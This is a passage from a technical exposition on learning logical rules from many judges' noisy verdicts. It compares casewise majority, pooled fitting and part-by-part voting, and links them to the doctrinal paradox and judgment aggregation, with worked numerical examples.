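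*Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) shows how much the difficulty of fitting a rule depends on which connectives the rule may use. Rules built with "and" alone, called conjunctions, can be learned from few verdicts, but they are hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a conjunction that does better than chance by a fixed margin, even when the best one fits nearly all the data. If rules may combine "and" with "or", as in "x1 and (x2 or x3)", finding the best fit takes only polynomial time. But because this class is so flexible, the number of verdicts needed to learn a rule can grow exponentially with the number of features.

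The hardness results also don't rule out a learner that may output any kind of rule. In *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025) found one whose running time for n features grows roughly like 2^(n^(1/3)), compared with 2^(n^(1/2)) for the previous best. For 1,000 features, these exponents are 10 and about 32, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

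They describe the method for disjunctions, which give a yes if at least one listed feature is present. (Swapping yes with no, and present with absent, turns the problem into one about conjunctions.) The method treats cases differently according to whether they have more than r features:

- On cases with at most r features, a polynomial of degree about √r approximates any disjunction, and the learner can fit one by linear programming.
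- If the best disjunction accepts almost all the cases with more than r features, the learner accepts all of them too.
- Otherwise, the learner guesses one such case that the best disjunction rejects. If the guess is right, none of that case's features is on the list, so the learner discards them all and starts again.

At most n/r correct guesses are needed, and choosing r = n^(2/3) makes both √r and n/r equal to n^(1/3). The resulting rule predicts verdicts well, but it is not a short list of conditions, so it does not recover the intended concept.

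In *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, Patel (2026) applies this learner to rules that join several conjunctions with "or", and refers to further progress on the problem in 2026 by Chen, Patel and Servedio. Feldman and colleagues point out that a polynomial-time version of the learner would give a method for learning any "or" of conjunctions, which they call a major open problem in learning theory.

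### Errors that are easier to handle

NP-hardness concerns the worst possible data, and some kinds of error never produce it. If verdicts flip at random at a rate η below one half, a learner can find a good conjunction in polynomial time without searching for the one with the fewest conflicts. Diochnos describes how to do this by adapting the elimination algorithm. A single accepted case is no longer enough to strike a condition, because the yes may be a flip, so the learner looks at all the cases that lack a given feature. If the correct rule requires the feature, every yes among them is a flip, and the share of yeses is about η. If the share is clearly higher, the learner strikes the condition. For example, if the correct rule is x1, all cases are equally likely and 10% of verdicts flip, the cases without x1 get 10% yeses and the cases without x2 get 50%.

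When judges' errors come from distorted rules and each judge gives one verdict, the errors look like flips whose rate varies from case to case. The rate on a case is the share of judges whose rules get it wrong. If all these rates stay below some fixed bound under one half, learning theorists call this Massart noise, and the correct rule is the one that fits best. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for threshold rules under Massart noise, but it guarantees only that the error on the noisy verdicts is at most slightly above the highest flip rate. If 40% of judges are wrong on one rare case and nearly all are right on the others, the guaranteed limit on the error is still about 40%.

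Diochnos proves that when chance decides which verdicts an adversary may change, at a rate η below one half, the pooled fit needs no larger a sample than the one that suffices for random flips. This is because each flip the adversary passes up saves the correct rule one conflict and saves any other rule at most one. An adversary who can choose which verdicts to change can do far more damage. In one of Diochnos's examples, changing slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the verdicts makes the pooled fit wrong on a fraction ε of the cases, because a bare majority of wrong verdicts on each of those cases is enough.

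The computation is hard because it combines different people's verdicts. If a single judge follows a conjunction without error, the elimination algorithm needs only one pass through the verdicts, even with thousands of features.

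## Learning each judge's rule and taking a majority on every case

A learner can avoid this computation by keeping the judges apart. It works out each judge's own rule and then gives every possible case the verdict that most of those rules give it, whether or not any judge saw the case. This is the casewise majority, and Zhang and Conitzer prove that it can also recover the correct rule. Their theorem has two conditions:

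- Any two rules in the class are at least a distance Δ apart, where Δ is positive.
- On every possible case, a randomly drawn judge gives the correct verdict with probability at least 1/2 + θ, where θ is positive.

Suppose there are N possible cases. The casewise majority is the correct rule with probability at least 1 − δ if there are at least on the order of log(N/δ)/θ² judges and each gives at least on the order of log(|C|·log N/(θδ))/Δ verdicts. Δ depends only on the rule class and the mix of cases, and θ depends on the judges' errors.

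### The hardest case decides

The condition on θ is Condorcet's assumption applied to each case separately, so a high average accuracy is not enough. Suppose judges are right 99% of the time on each of 1,023 cases and 45% on one more. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that one case, so the learner fails to recover the rule, however rare the case is.

The hardest cases are often the ones where the features nearly balance. Suppose there are 11 features, and each rule gives them all equal weight, for or against. Each judge has an independent 10% chance of getting the direction of each weight wrong. If all 11 features favour the same patient under the correct rule, a judge errs about three times in 10,000. If they split six to five, a judge is right only 68% of the time. With 101 features that split 51 to 50, a judge is right only 55% of the time. Zhang and Conitzer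 show that θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in this model, so the casewise majority needs many more judges as the number of features grows.

When the rule is a conjunction, small errors by each judge can make the majority wrong. Suppose the correct rule is x1, there are ten features, and each judge independently has a 10% chance of getting each feature wrong, by omitting x1 or by adding one of the others. A judge accepts the case in which only x1 is present if their rule includes none of the other nine features, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The majority therefore rejects a case it should accept, even though the average judge is right about nine of the ten features.

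### How many judges and verdicts

The first step of the proof is to show that the learner gets every judge's rule exactly right. Each judge applies a rule from the class without error, so the ordinary PAC bound applies to each judge. The learner allows a failure probability of δ/(2m) for each of the m judges, so the probability that it gets at least one rule wrong is at most δ/2.

The second step is the vote. On any one case, the m rules are independent and each is right with probability at least 1/2 + θ. The Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, shows that the chance of a wrong majority or a tie is at most e^(−θ²m/2). If this is at most δ/(2N), the chance of a mistake on any of the N cases is at most δ/2. Solving for m gives

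m ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ)/θ².

For 1,024 cases, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,100 judges. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality has the smaller bound e^(−2θ²m), which reduces this to about 530. The number of cases has little effect. Twenty features produce more than a million cases, but the first formula still gives only about 3,500 judges. Halving θ quadruples the number of judges needed.

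The number of verdicts per judge is a bigger obstacle. If the rules are conjunctions of ten features and all cases are equally likely, Δ is 1/1,024, and the PAC bound gives about 37,000 random cases per judge, or nearly 80 million verdicts in total. Asking every judge about each of the 1,024 possible cases once would take far fewer verdicts.

### When the result is not in the rule class

The majority of several conjunctions need not be a conjunction, as with Alice, Bob and Charlie's rules. This can't happen when both steps of the proof succeed, because the majority's rule is then the correct rule. A result outside the class means that there were too few judges or verdicts, the judges don't meet the condition on θ, or the class doesn't contain the correct rule. Zhang and Conitzer then let the learner output any rule from the class, since it has already failed.

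A better choice is the rule in the class that is closest to the majority's rule. If the majority is wrong on cases with a total probability below Δ/2, the closest rule is the correct one, because every other rule in the class is more than Δ/2 from the majority's rule.

The majority's rule can belong to the class and still be wrong. If the intended rule is "x1, x2 and x3" and 60% of judges leave out x3, the majority's rule is "x1 and x2", which is also in the class, so its form doesn't reveal the error.

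### Infinitely many cases

If a feature is a quantity such as exact waiting time, there are infinitely many possible cases. The proof adds up the chance of a wrong majority over all of them, so its formula no longer gives a finite number of judges. Zhang and Conitzer warn that majority voting may fail with such features.

If the rule class is finite and the condition on θ holds, a finite number of judges is always enough. Suppose every rule compares a patient's waiting time with a threshold, which is a whole number of months from 1 to 100. Waiting times between two neighbouring thresholds get the same verdict from every rule, so the learner can count them as one case, which leaves 101 cases. In general, |C| rules divide the cases into at most 2^|C| such groups. The number of judges needed can still be very large. For 1,024 rules, the proof's constants give about 143,000 judges in the worst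 case.

If the threshold can be any number, the majority will almost never recover it exactly. The majority's threshold is the median of the judges' thresholds, which may approach the correct one as more judges are added. For cases close to the correct threshold, judges may also be right barely more than half the time, so no positive θ covers every case.

The pooled fit can handle infinitely many cases if the learner needs only a good approximation. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) studies a population that votes on a possibly infinite list of yes-or-no issues. The learner sees a random sample of individual votes. Qiu's method, called "majority vote" in the paper, is a pooled fit because it selects the allowed set of answers that matches the most sampled votes. The number of votes needed depends on the VC dimension of the allowed sets, which is the largest number of issues on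 which they can produce every pattern of yes and no. The VC dimension is 1 for rules that accept everything above some threshold, however many thresholds there are. With enough votes, the chosen answers match the population nearly as well as any allowed set does, but Qiu does not assume that the population is right.

### Why the pooled fit needs less from the judges

As already noted, the pooled fit also recovers the correct rule if most judges are right on every case. A short calculation gives the size of its gap. Let P(x) be the probability of case x, and p(x) the probability that a random judge is right on it. The correct rule c\* conflicts with a random judge on x with probability 1 − p(x). A rule c′ that gives the opposite verdict on x conflicts with probability p(x). On cases where c′ and c\* agree, they conflict with the judge equally often. Therefore

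E[d(c′, c_ν)] − E[d(c\*, c_ν)] = Σ P(x)·(2p(x) − 1),

where the sum runs over the cases on which c′ and c\* differ. Each factor 2p(x) − 1 is at least 2θ, and the probabilities P(x) add up to d(c′, c\*), which is at least Δ. So the correct rule is ahead of every other rule by at least 2θΔ, and this is the gap that the pooled fit needs.

The converse fails, as the earlier example with equal numbers of judges using x1, "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3" shows. The correct rule there is x1. Let x1 be present half the time and x2 and x3 60% of the time each, all independently. Every judge rightly rejects the cases without x1. The other cases are as follows:

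| Case | How often it occurs | Judges who rightly accept it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 8% | one third |
| (1, 0, 1) | 12% | two thirds |
| (1, 1, 0) | 12% | two thirds |
| (1, 1, 1) | 18% | all |

The casewise majority wrongly rejects (1, 0, 0), no matter how many judges vote. But x1 has the lowest expected disagreement distance from a random judge of any conjunction, at 0.133, compared with 0.147 for the next best, "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3". The pooled fit can choose a rule that disagrees with most judges on a hard case if the rule agrees with them enough on easier ones.

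This can happen without a contrived set of judges. In the example with ten features, where judges got each condition wrong 10% of the time, the majority was wrong on the case with only x1 present. If all 1,024 cases are equally likely, x1 still has a gap of about 0.049 over the next best conjunction, so the pooled fit recovers it.

Zhang and Conitzer compare the two methods differently. They note that only the casewise majority needs a finite set of cases, and that Δ is always positive, whereas the pooled fit's gap condition can fail. In their extreme example of such a failure, all the judges hold the same wrong rule. But no judge is right on any case where that rule differs from the correct one, so the condition on θ also fails. The derivation shows that whenever the casewise majority's conditions hold, the gap condition holds at the correct rule.

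The pooled fit may still need many more judges. With ten features, equally likely cases and θ = 0.1, the gap might be as small as 0.0002, and the constants in the pooled fit's theorem then give a bound of more than five billion verdicts. This bound is very pessimistic. On the cases where a wrong rule differs from the correct one, at least 60% of verdicts on average agree with the correct rule. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those verdicts alone shows that about 513,000 verdicts in total are enough if each comes from a different judge. The casewise majority needs only 2,100 judges, but it needs nearly 80 million random verdicts from them.

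### Learning too little about each judge

The guarantee for the casewise majority relies on learning each judge's rule exactly. Suppose no judge makes errors, the correct rule has five of ten features as conditions, and each judge sees 13 cases drawn uniformly at random. The elimination algorithm removes a superfluous condition only when the judge accepts a case without that feature, which happens on one case in 64. After 13 cases, any given superfluous condition remains in more than 80% of the learned rules. The majority vote of the learned rules is therefore wrong, and adding judges makes that more certain. Yet if the learner ran the same algorithm once on the pooled verdicts of 1,000 such judges, it would almost certainly find the correct rule.

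The Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare, provides 13 comparisons per respondent. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, considered this too few for accurate individual models, so they learned one model for each of 197 countries. They also fitted a single pooled model to 100 responses from each country. They then simulated 100 decisions designed to divide the countries, each with 100 options. A vote among the country models chose the same option as the pooled model 84% of the time. The two methods can therefore behave much alike on real people's judgments, although nobody knows which choices were correct.

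Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) had more data per person in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. They collected about 100 comparisons from each voter for a service that distributes donated food, and learned models that predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. They prove that prediction errors can make majority-based voting methods likely to reverse the order of two options, even when the true margins are substantial. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option below it in a voter's ranking, is much more robust to these errors. But if the only options are yes and no, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote.

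Prediction errors do more damage when they share a direction. If each learned rule independently mispredicted its judge with 10% probability on every case, θ would fall from 0.1 to 0.08, and about 3,300 judges would be enough to compensate. The elimination algorithm errs only towards rejection, so adding judges can't correct its errors.

However, a learner might not need any judge's full rule, because the casewise majority depends only on the share of judges who accept each case. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) model people who score options by a weighted sum of features, with weights that differ from person to person. If the researcher can choose any comparison and has access to a large population, one comparison per person reveals the average weights but not how much people vary. Two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of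 weights, even though they reveal little about any individual.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Researchers usually control which cases people see, so they can choose the most informative ones, a method called active learning. Zhang and Conitzer state informally that their theorem extends to this method. The learner runs an active learning algorithm on each judge, then takes the majority verdict of the learned rules on each case. Under the same conditions, and with enough judges and verdicts, this procedure recovers the correct rule.

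For conjunctions, the saving is very large. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the standard method, which starts from the case with every feature present and removes one feature at a time. If the judge then says no, the missing feature is on the judge's list. For Alice, Bob and Charlie, the questions are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Alice's answer to (0, 1, 1) would show whether her rule is x1 or "always yes", and Charlie's answer to the same question would show whether his list contains x1 as well as x2.

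With ten features, each judge answers ten questions, so 2,100 judges give about 21,000 verdicts instead of 80 million. No method can always learn a judge's rule with fewer than ten questions, because nine yes-or-no answers can form only 512 patterns, too few to distinguish all 1,024 conjunctions.

Letting the learner choose cases can also make richer rule classes learnable. According to Servedio, a learner that can ask about cases of its choice, in addition to seeing random ones, can efficiently learn any rule that joins a moderate number of conjunctions with "or", as long as the conjunctions only require features to be present. "x1 and (x2 or x3)" is such a rule, because it equals "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)".

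These methods rely on judges who answer consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a kidney allocation study in which people departed from their own most common answer 10% to 18% of the time on some repeated comparisons. A judge who gets 10% of questions wrong will answer all ten questions about a conjunction correctly only 35% of the time.

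Keswani and colleagues simulated people choosing between patients, and compared two active learning methods with random questioning. When the simulated people weighed ten features and changed their weights after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because its earlier questions had been chosen to suit the old weights. Active learning also lost most of its advantage when people's rules were far from the class of rules the learner could fit. When the only problem was random noise in the answers, a Bayesian version that asks the question with the highest expected information still learned faster than random questioning.

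## Voting on the parts of the rule instead of the verdicts

A conjunction is a list of conditions, so judges can also vote on each condition separately. Alice's rule is x1, Bob's is "x1 and x3" and Charlie's is "x1 and x2". All three require x1, but only Bob requires x3 and only Charlie requires x2, so a majority vote on each condition keeps x1 and drops x2 and x3. The resulting rule, x1, accepts (1, 0, 0), although Bob and Charlie both reject that case. Unlike the casewise majority, this vote always produces a conjunction, because any list of conditions forms a conjunction.

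### The doctrinal paradox

Courts face the same conflict. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, give the standard example, from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a binding contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Binding contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
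|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the doctrinal paradox, most of the judges think there was a contract, most think the defendant broke it, and most think the defendant is not liable. In premise-based voting, the court votes on the contract and on the breach and derives the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. In conclusion-based voting, each judge works out a verdict and the court counts only the verdicts, so the defendant is not liable.

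The judges on the court agree about the law and disagree about the facts, whereas Alice, Bob and Charlie agree about the facts of each case and disagree about the rule. But the logic is the same. All three require x1, which is present in (1, 0, 0), so a judge accepts that case only if the judge requires neither x2 nor x3:

| | x2 is not required | x3 is not required | Accept (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
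| Alice | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Charlie | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The casewise majority is a conclusion-based vote on every case, and the part-by-part vote is a premise-based one.

Premise-based voting can overrule a unanimous group. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives an example with three premises in which each of three people rejects a different one. Every premise wins by two to one, so the group accepts a conclusion that all its members reject. The same happens if three moral judges each add a different unnecessary condition to x1. All of them reject the case in which only x1 is present, but the vote on conditions accepts it, which is the right verdict if the correct rule is x1.

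List also calculates how often the paradox occurs. If each person is equally likely to accept both of two premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, the probability of the paradox approaches 25% as the group grows. This is because each premise wins a majority half the time, independently of the other, while only about a quarter of the group accepts both. In large groups, small differences in opinion can change the probability greatly. Suppose that 49% of people accept both premises, 20% accept only the first, 20% only the second, and 11% neither. A group of 1,501 such people produces the paradox 78% of the time. If 51% accept both and 9% neither, the probability falls to 22%.

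### Which vote finds the right answer

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the two procedures on questions that have a right answer. In their example, a university department votes on tenure. A candidate deserves tenure if both their teaching and their research are good enough. Each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right about the teaching and of being right about the research, and all these judgments are independent.

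If the candidate deserves tenure, a voter supports it only if they are right about both the teaching and the research, which has probability p². If p is below 1/√2 (about 0.707), this probability is below one half, and a large department that votes directly on tenure will almost always refuse a deserving candidate, even though most voters are right about the teaching and most are right about the research. For example, if p is 0.6, 36% of voters favour tenure on average, and a department of 101 voters has a majority for it about 0.2% of the time. Separate votes on teaching and research would get both questions right about 96% of the time.

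Voting on verdicts becomes less reliable as the rule gains conditions. If a case meets all k conditions, a voter who judges each one correctly with independent probability p accepts the case with probability p^k. With many voters, the majority reliably accepts it only if p is greater than 2^(−1/k), which is 0.79 for three conditions, 0.87 for five, 0.93 for ten and 0.97 for twenty. Voting on each condition separately still requires only that p be above one half, as long as there are enough voters for the majority to get every condition right.

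A group can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For instance, it may correctly reject a candidate who teaches well but has weak research because most voters believe the candidate teaches badly but has strong research. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that if only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, voting on the premises is always at least as good as voting on the verdict. Whenever most voters are right about both premises, a majority is right about each. But a majority can be right about each premise even when most voters are not right about both, because the two majorities can consist of different people.

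Recovering a rule requires right reasons in this sense, since the learner must get every condition right. For conjunctions, a similar argument shows that the part-by-part vote recovers the correct rule whenever the majority verdict is right on every combination of features. When only x2 is missing, a judge says yes exactly when x2 is not on the judge's list. The majority therefore says yes in that case exactly when the part-by-part vote leaves x2 out of the rule.

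Bovens and Rabinowicz find that if a correct answer counts whatever the reasons behind it, conclusion-based voting can do better when there are few voters, p is low, and few candidates deserve tenure. Suppose there are three voters, p is 0.6, and each candidate has a 50% chance of being good enough at teaching and, independently, a 50% chance of being good enough at research. Conclusion-based voting is then right 73% of the time and premise-based voting 71%. But conclusion-based voting does better here mostly because it rejects more candidates. Only a quarter of candidates deserve tenure, so rejecting everyone would be right 75% of the time.

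Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the chance of refusing a deserving candidate with the chance of accepting a candidate who meets only one of the two standards, the hardest kind of undeserving candidate to refuse. If both errors count equally, premise-based voting is better for every odd number of voters from three up and every p above one half.

If wrongful acceptances count for more than wrongful refusals, the better procedure depends on p. If wrongful acceptances have weight w and wrongful refusals have weight 1 − w, premise-based voting with three voters is better exactly when p is greater than w. The two procedures differ only if one voter accepts both premises, another accepts only the teaching and the third accepts only the research. This is p/(1 − p) times as likely for a deserving candidate as for one who meets a single standard, so accepting, as premise-based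 voting does, is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds w/(1 − w). If a wrongful acceptance is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, p must be above two thirds. In larger groups, a lower p is enough.

Premise-based voting also gives people a reason to lie. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe a voter who accepts one premise, rejects the other and suspects that the rest of the group will accept both. This voter can help block the conclusion by voting against both premises. In a conclusion-based vote, the voter can do no more to block it than honestly vote no. Endriss and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to determine whether a lie would help in premise-based voting. This makes manipulation hard in the worst case, but with only two or three premises, a voter can easily work out whether to lie.

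### Judges who add unnecessary conditions

Suppose the correct rule is x1 and 20 other features are irrelevant. Every judge requires x1, but also adds each irrelevant feature as a condition with probability 0.1, independently, so the average judge has two unnecessary conditions. Each feature is present in half of all cases, independently of the others.

If a case has x1 but lacks ten of the irrelevant features, a judge accepts it only if none of those ten is on the judge's list. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the casewise majority rejects the case. A majority accepts a case with x1 only if the case lacks at most six irrelevant features, since 0.9⁶ is 53% and 0.9⁷ is 48%. The casewise majority wrongly rejects 94% of the cases it should accept.

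The pooled fit fails too. On cases with x1, judges say yes only 36% of the time on average, so "always no" matches more of their verdicts than the correct rule, x1, does. On cases without x1, both rules agree with every judge. Overall, x1 conflicts with 32% of verdicts and "always no" with 18%. Excluding "always no" from the rule class would hardly help, because the best-fitting conjunction would then require x1 and any eight of the irrelevant features, and would accept one case in 512.

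A vote on each condition solves the problem easily, because only about 10% of judges list any particular irrelevant feature. With 11 judges, the chance that a majority lists even one of the 20 is about 0.6%. To learn the lists, a researcher can show each judge the 21 cases that lack exactly one feature, which takes 231 verdicts in total. The three methods differ in how many irrelevant features they can handle when judges err in this way:

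| Method | Irrelevant features it can handle |
|---|---|
| Casewise majority | up to 6 |
| Pooled fit | up to 12 |
| Part-by-part vote | any number, with enough judges |

The number of judges needed for the part-by-part vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. By Hoeffding's inequality, 31 judges are enough to exclude 1,000 irrelevant features with 95% probability, but each judge would have to answer about 1,000 questions.

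The learner can also estimate the result of the vote from random cases, without working out any judge's list. For each feature, it divides the share of yeses on cases that lack the feature by the share on cases that have it. For an irrelevant feature, these shares are 17.0% and 18.9%, and their ratio is 0.9, which is exactly the proportion of judges who do not require the feature. For x1, the ratio is zero because no judge accepts a case that lacks it. The learner keeps a condition if the ratio is below one half. With 1,000 judges who each give a single verdict, this sorts all 21 features correctly more than 99% of the time. The method relies on judges adding each condition independently of the others. If some judges have much longer lists, they accept fewer cases, so the ratio gives their opinions too little weight.

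The part-by-part vote does better here only because the errors are spread over many judges. Suppose instead that 10% of judges add all 20 irrelevant conditions and the rest add none. Each irrelevant condition still has 10% support, but 90% of judges have exactly the right rule, so all three methods recover it. List makes a similar point about voting on propositions. If each person is either right about both premises or wrong about both, premise-based and conclusion-based voting always agree.

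A part-by-part vote also can't make up for learning the judges' lists badly. In the earlier example where each judge saw only 13 random cases, a vote on the conditions in the learned rules would keep all the unnecessary ones.

### Finding the weights without a model of each judge

Zhang and Conitzer use the same idea for rules that add up weights. Each of n features is now +1 or −1, depending on which patient it favours. A rule multiplies each feature by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results, and the verdict is yes if the total is positive. n is odd so that the total is never zero. They compare the learning problem to a pass-or-fail exam made up of true-or-false questions. The correct weights are the answer key, and each examiner marks with a somewhat faulty key. The learner sees only the students' answers and whether they passed, and has to reconstruct the correct key.

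Their Algorithm 1 treats each feature separately. It counts how many verdicts match the feature's value (+1 with a yes or −1 with a no) and how many don't. The feature's weight is +1 if matches are more common and −1 otherwise.

To see why this works, suppose that all combinations of features are equally likely. If a judge's total for the other n − 1 features isn't zero, a given feature can't change the verdict, and it matches the verdict half the time. If the other features cancel out, this feature decides the verdict, so it always matches if the judge's weight on it is +1 and never matches if the weight is −1. With 11 features, the other ten cancel out 25% of the time, so a feature with a weight of +1 matches the verdict in 62% of cases. With 101 features, the others cancel out only 8% of the time, and the feature matches in 54% of cases.

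The judge's other weights, right or wrong, do not affect how often the other features cancel out, because every feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each verdict therefore shifts the balance between matches and mismatches by the same average amount, whichever judge gives it, and the direction depends only on that judge's weight for the feature in question. With equal numbers of verdicts from each judge, the total is proportional to the margin by which judges with a weight of +1 outnumber those with −1. The algorithm can therefore estimate the result of a vote on each weight without modeling each judge separately.

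The algorithm only needs to count. As before, each judge has probability η of replacing each correct weight with a coin toss, so each weight is wrong with probability η/2. By Theorem 3 of Zhang and Conitzer, the algorithm recovers the correct rule with probability at least 1 − δ if there are on the order of ln(n/δ)/(1 − η)² judges and n·ln(n/δ)/(1 − η)² verdicts in total. For 101 features and judges who get each weight wrong 10% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% chance of recovery with about 3,800 judges and one verdict each.

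For the same problem, Zhang and Conitzer's general theorems give upper bounds on the number of verdicts needed that grow like n² for the pooled fit and n^(7/2) for the casewise majority, where n is the number of features. If the number of features increases tenfold, the bound for Algorithm 1 grows by a factor of slightly more than 10, the bound for the pooled fit by 100 and the bound for the casewise majority by about 3,000. The two general methods may need far fewer verdicts than their bounds.

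However, the n² figure holds only if judges get nearly all their weights right, because it relies on the gap of order 1/√n mentioned earlier. When a judge already has other weights wrong, changing one more weight in a rule alters its distance from that judge much less. For example, with three features, a judge with the weights (1, −1, 1) disagrees with the correct rule (1, 1, 1) in half of all cases, and with the wrong rule (−1, 1, 1) equally often. If judges get a fixed share of their weights wrong, the gap shrinks like 1/n, and the theorem's bound for the pooled fit grows like n³. Algorithm 1 still has the smallest bound.

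Zhang and Conitzer also prove that no method could do much better than Algorithm 1. By Theorem 5, recovery requires on the order of log(n/δ)/(1 − η)² judges even if the learner knows every judge's weights exactly. The learner can do no better than to take a majority on each weight, and all n majorities must be right. Theorem 6 covers judges who each give one verdict, and it assumes that 1 − η is not much smaller than 1/√n. Each verdict provides at most on the order of (1 − η)² bits of information about the correct weights, and the learner must find n bits, which takes on the order of n/(1 − η)² verdicts. In this setting, Algorithm 1 is within a factor of log(n/δ) of the best possible.

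Theorem 4 extends the approach to features that vary continuously, each with its own normal distribution, and to whole-number weights from −d to d. A feature with a weight of 3 decides about three times as many verdicts as one with a weight of 1 and the same variability. Algorithm 2 can therefore infer the ratios between the weights from each feature's correlation with the verdicts. It recovers the weights up to a common positive factor, which does not affect the verdicts. For a fixed d, the numbers of judges and verdicts are of the same order as in Theorem 3, but the constants in the proof contain high powers of d. Theorem 4 also assumes that judges sometimes get the sign of a weight wrong but never its size.

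### Features that occur together

Algorithm 1 relies on the features being independent and can fail when they are not, even if no judge makes an error. Suppose there are three features, and the correct rule gives x1 and x2 a weight of +1 and x3 a weight of −1. In 80% of cases all three features are equal, and in the rest each is +1 or −1 at random. Whenever they are equal, x1 and x2 together outweigh x3, so the verdict matches x3 despite its negative weight. Overall, x3 matches 85% of the verdicts, so Algorithm 1 gives it a weight of +1. The pooled fit would recover the correct rule, because with enough verdicts only that rule has no conflicts.

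A vote on the judges' actual lists can also go wrong when features occur together. Suppose a hospital records whether the patient on the left can climb stairs, walk a mile and carry shopping, and patients can nearly always do all three or none. Every judge requires the patient to be reasonably fit and the younger of the pair. A third of the judges test fitness by stairs, a third by walking and a third by shopping, so their verdicts agree on almost every case. But each fitness condition gets only a third of the votes, so the part-by-part vote drops all three and keeps only age. If half the patients are fit and half are the younger of the pair, independently, then in about a quarter of all cases the resulting rule accepts a patient whom every judge rejects.

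Both of the other methods produce rules that match nearly all the verdicts in this example. Both rules require the patient to be younger. The casewise majority also requires at least two of the three abilities, while the pooled fit requires one of them. If the correct rule names a particular ability, such as walking a mile, the verdicts on ordinary patients barely distinguish it from the alternatives. The difference would show only in the rare patients who have some of these abilities but not others, and most judges would be wrong about some of those patients.

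The hospital could correct the result by recording a single feature, fitness, which every judge would then require. The result therefore depends on how the programmer divides the rule into parts. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe the same problem in premise-based voting. A group may reject each of four propositions A, B, C and D, but accept both "A or B" and "C or D". Asked whether both compound statements are true, the group answers no if it votes on the four propositions and yes if it votes on the two compounds. Someone could deliberately remove a popular condition from a rule by splitting the condition into several near-synonyms, so that the judges divide their votes among them.

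The parts must also be able to vary independently, or the result may fall outside the rule class. Suppose rules in the class can have at most two conditions, and three judges have the rules "x1 and x2", "x1 and x3" and "x2 and x3". Each condition wins by two votes to one, so the vote produces "x1, x2 and x3", which has too many conditions.

### Aggregation that respects "and"

Perhaps some formula other than the majority could combine the judges' verdicts case by case and still always produce a conjunction. Such a formula would take the judges' verdicts on a case and output the group's verdict on that case. Since a conjunction accepts the overlap of two cases exactly when it accepts both, the formula f must satisfy the following equation if every judge uses a conjunction:

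f(u ∧ v) = f(u) ∧ f(v)

Here u and v are the judges' verdicts on two cases, and u ∧ v has a yes for each judge who accepts both.

This is the property that identified conjunctions of features, with judges in place of features. So f either always gives the same answer or outputs yes exactly when every judge in some fixed set votes yes. Social choice theorists call the latter an oligarchy. If all judges count equally, the only possible oligarchy contains all of them, so the group accepts a case only if every judge does. The resulting rule contains every condition that any judge lists. With 20 irrelevant conditions and 11 judges, it would include about 14 of those conditions.

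Endriss and colleagues cite List and Pettit's original proof that, for suitable sets of linked propositions, no procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgments while treating all people alike and all propositions alike. The unanimity rule avoids this impossibility theorem only by treating a proposition differently from its negation, since one person can block a yes but blocking a no takes everyone.

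A programmer might accept a formula that breaks the equation only occasionally, but the majority breaks it often. If each judge's verdicts on two cases are like independent coin tosses, a large group's majority accepts both cases but rejects their overlap about a quarter of the time, as in List's calculation. Nehama's *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2018) shows that a formula that rarely breaks the equation must be close to an oligarchy or to a constant answer. But the guarantee weakens as the group grows. As Filmus and colleagues state the result, if n judges' verdicts break the equation with probability ε, the formula differs from an oligarchy or a constant with probability at most of order (nε)^(1/3). For 1,000 judges and a failure rate of one in 1,000, that bound is of order 1, so it rules out almost nothing.

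Filmus and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of judges. They show that the formula must be within any chosen distance of an oligarchy or a constant if the failure rate is low enough, and that the same threshold works for groups of any size. In their proof, they fix the verdicts on one case and average over the verdicts on the other. They show that a formula that nearly satisfies the equation must depend almost entirely on a few judges, which reduces the problem to one they can solve exactly.

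Nehama calls the assumption that verdicts are like coin tosses "certainly unrealistic". Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, relax it. Judges must still be independent, but their opinions can follow any distribution that gives every permitted combination a positive probability. The theorem covers every logical link between yes-or-no questions, not just "and", and each question can have its own formula. In general, if a set of formulas rarely breaks the link, it is close to a set that never does. But the failure rate their proof requires involves a tower of repeated exponentials, so it is extraordinarily small. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, proves a similar result for groups that sort objects into categories and must leave none empty. With one small exception, if the group decides on each object separately and almost always fills every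 category, either its decision on some object is nearly constant or it nearly copies one person's classification, perhaps with the categories renamed.

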